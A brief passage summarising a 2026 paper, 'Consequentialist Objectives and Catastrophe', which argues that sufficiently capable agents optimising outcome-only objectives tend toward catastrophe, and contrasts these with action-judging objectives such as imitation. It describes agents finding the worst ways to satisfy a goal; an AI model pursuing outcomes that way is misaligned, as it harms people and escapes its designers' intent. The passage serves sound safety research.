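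*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that, under conditions it describes as natural, virtually any objective that judges only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, but that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. The paper contrasts these objectives with ones that judge actions directly, as when a model imitates what people do. By this argument, a parent can safely reward a child for a result as crude as "be ready by eight" because the child lacks the practice and ability to find the worst way of achieving it.
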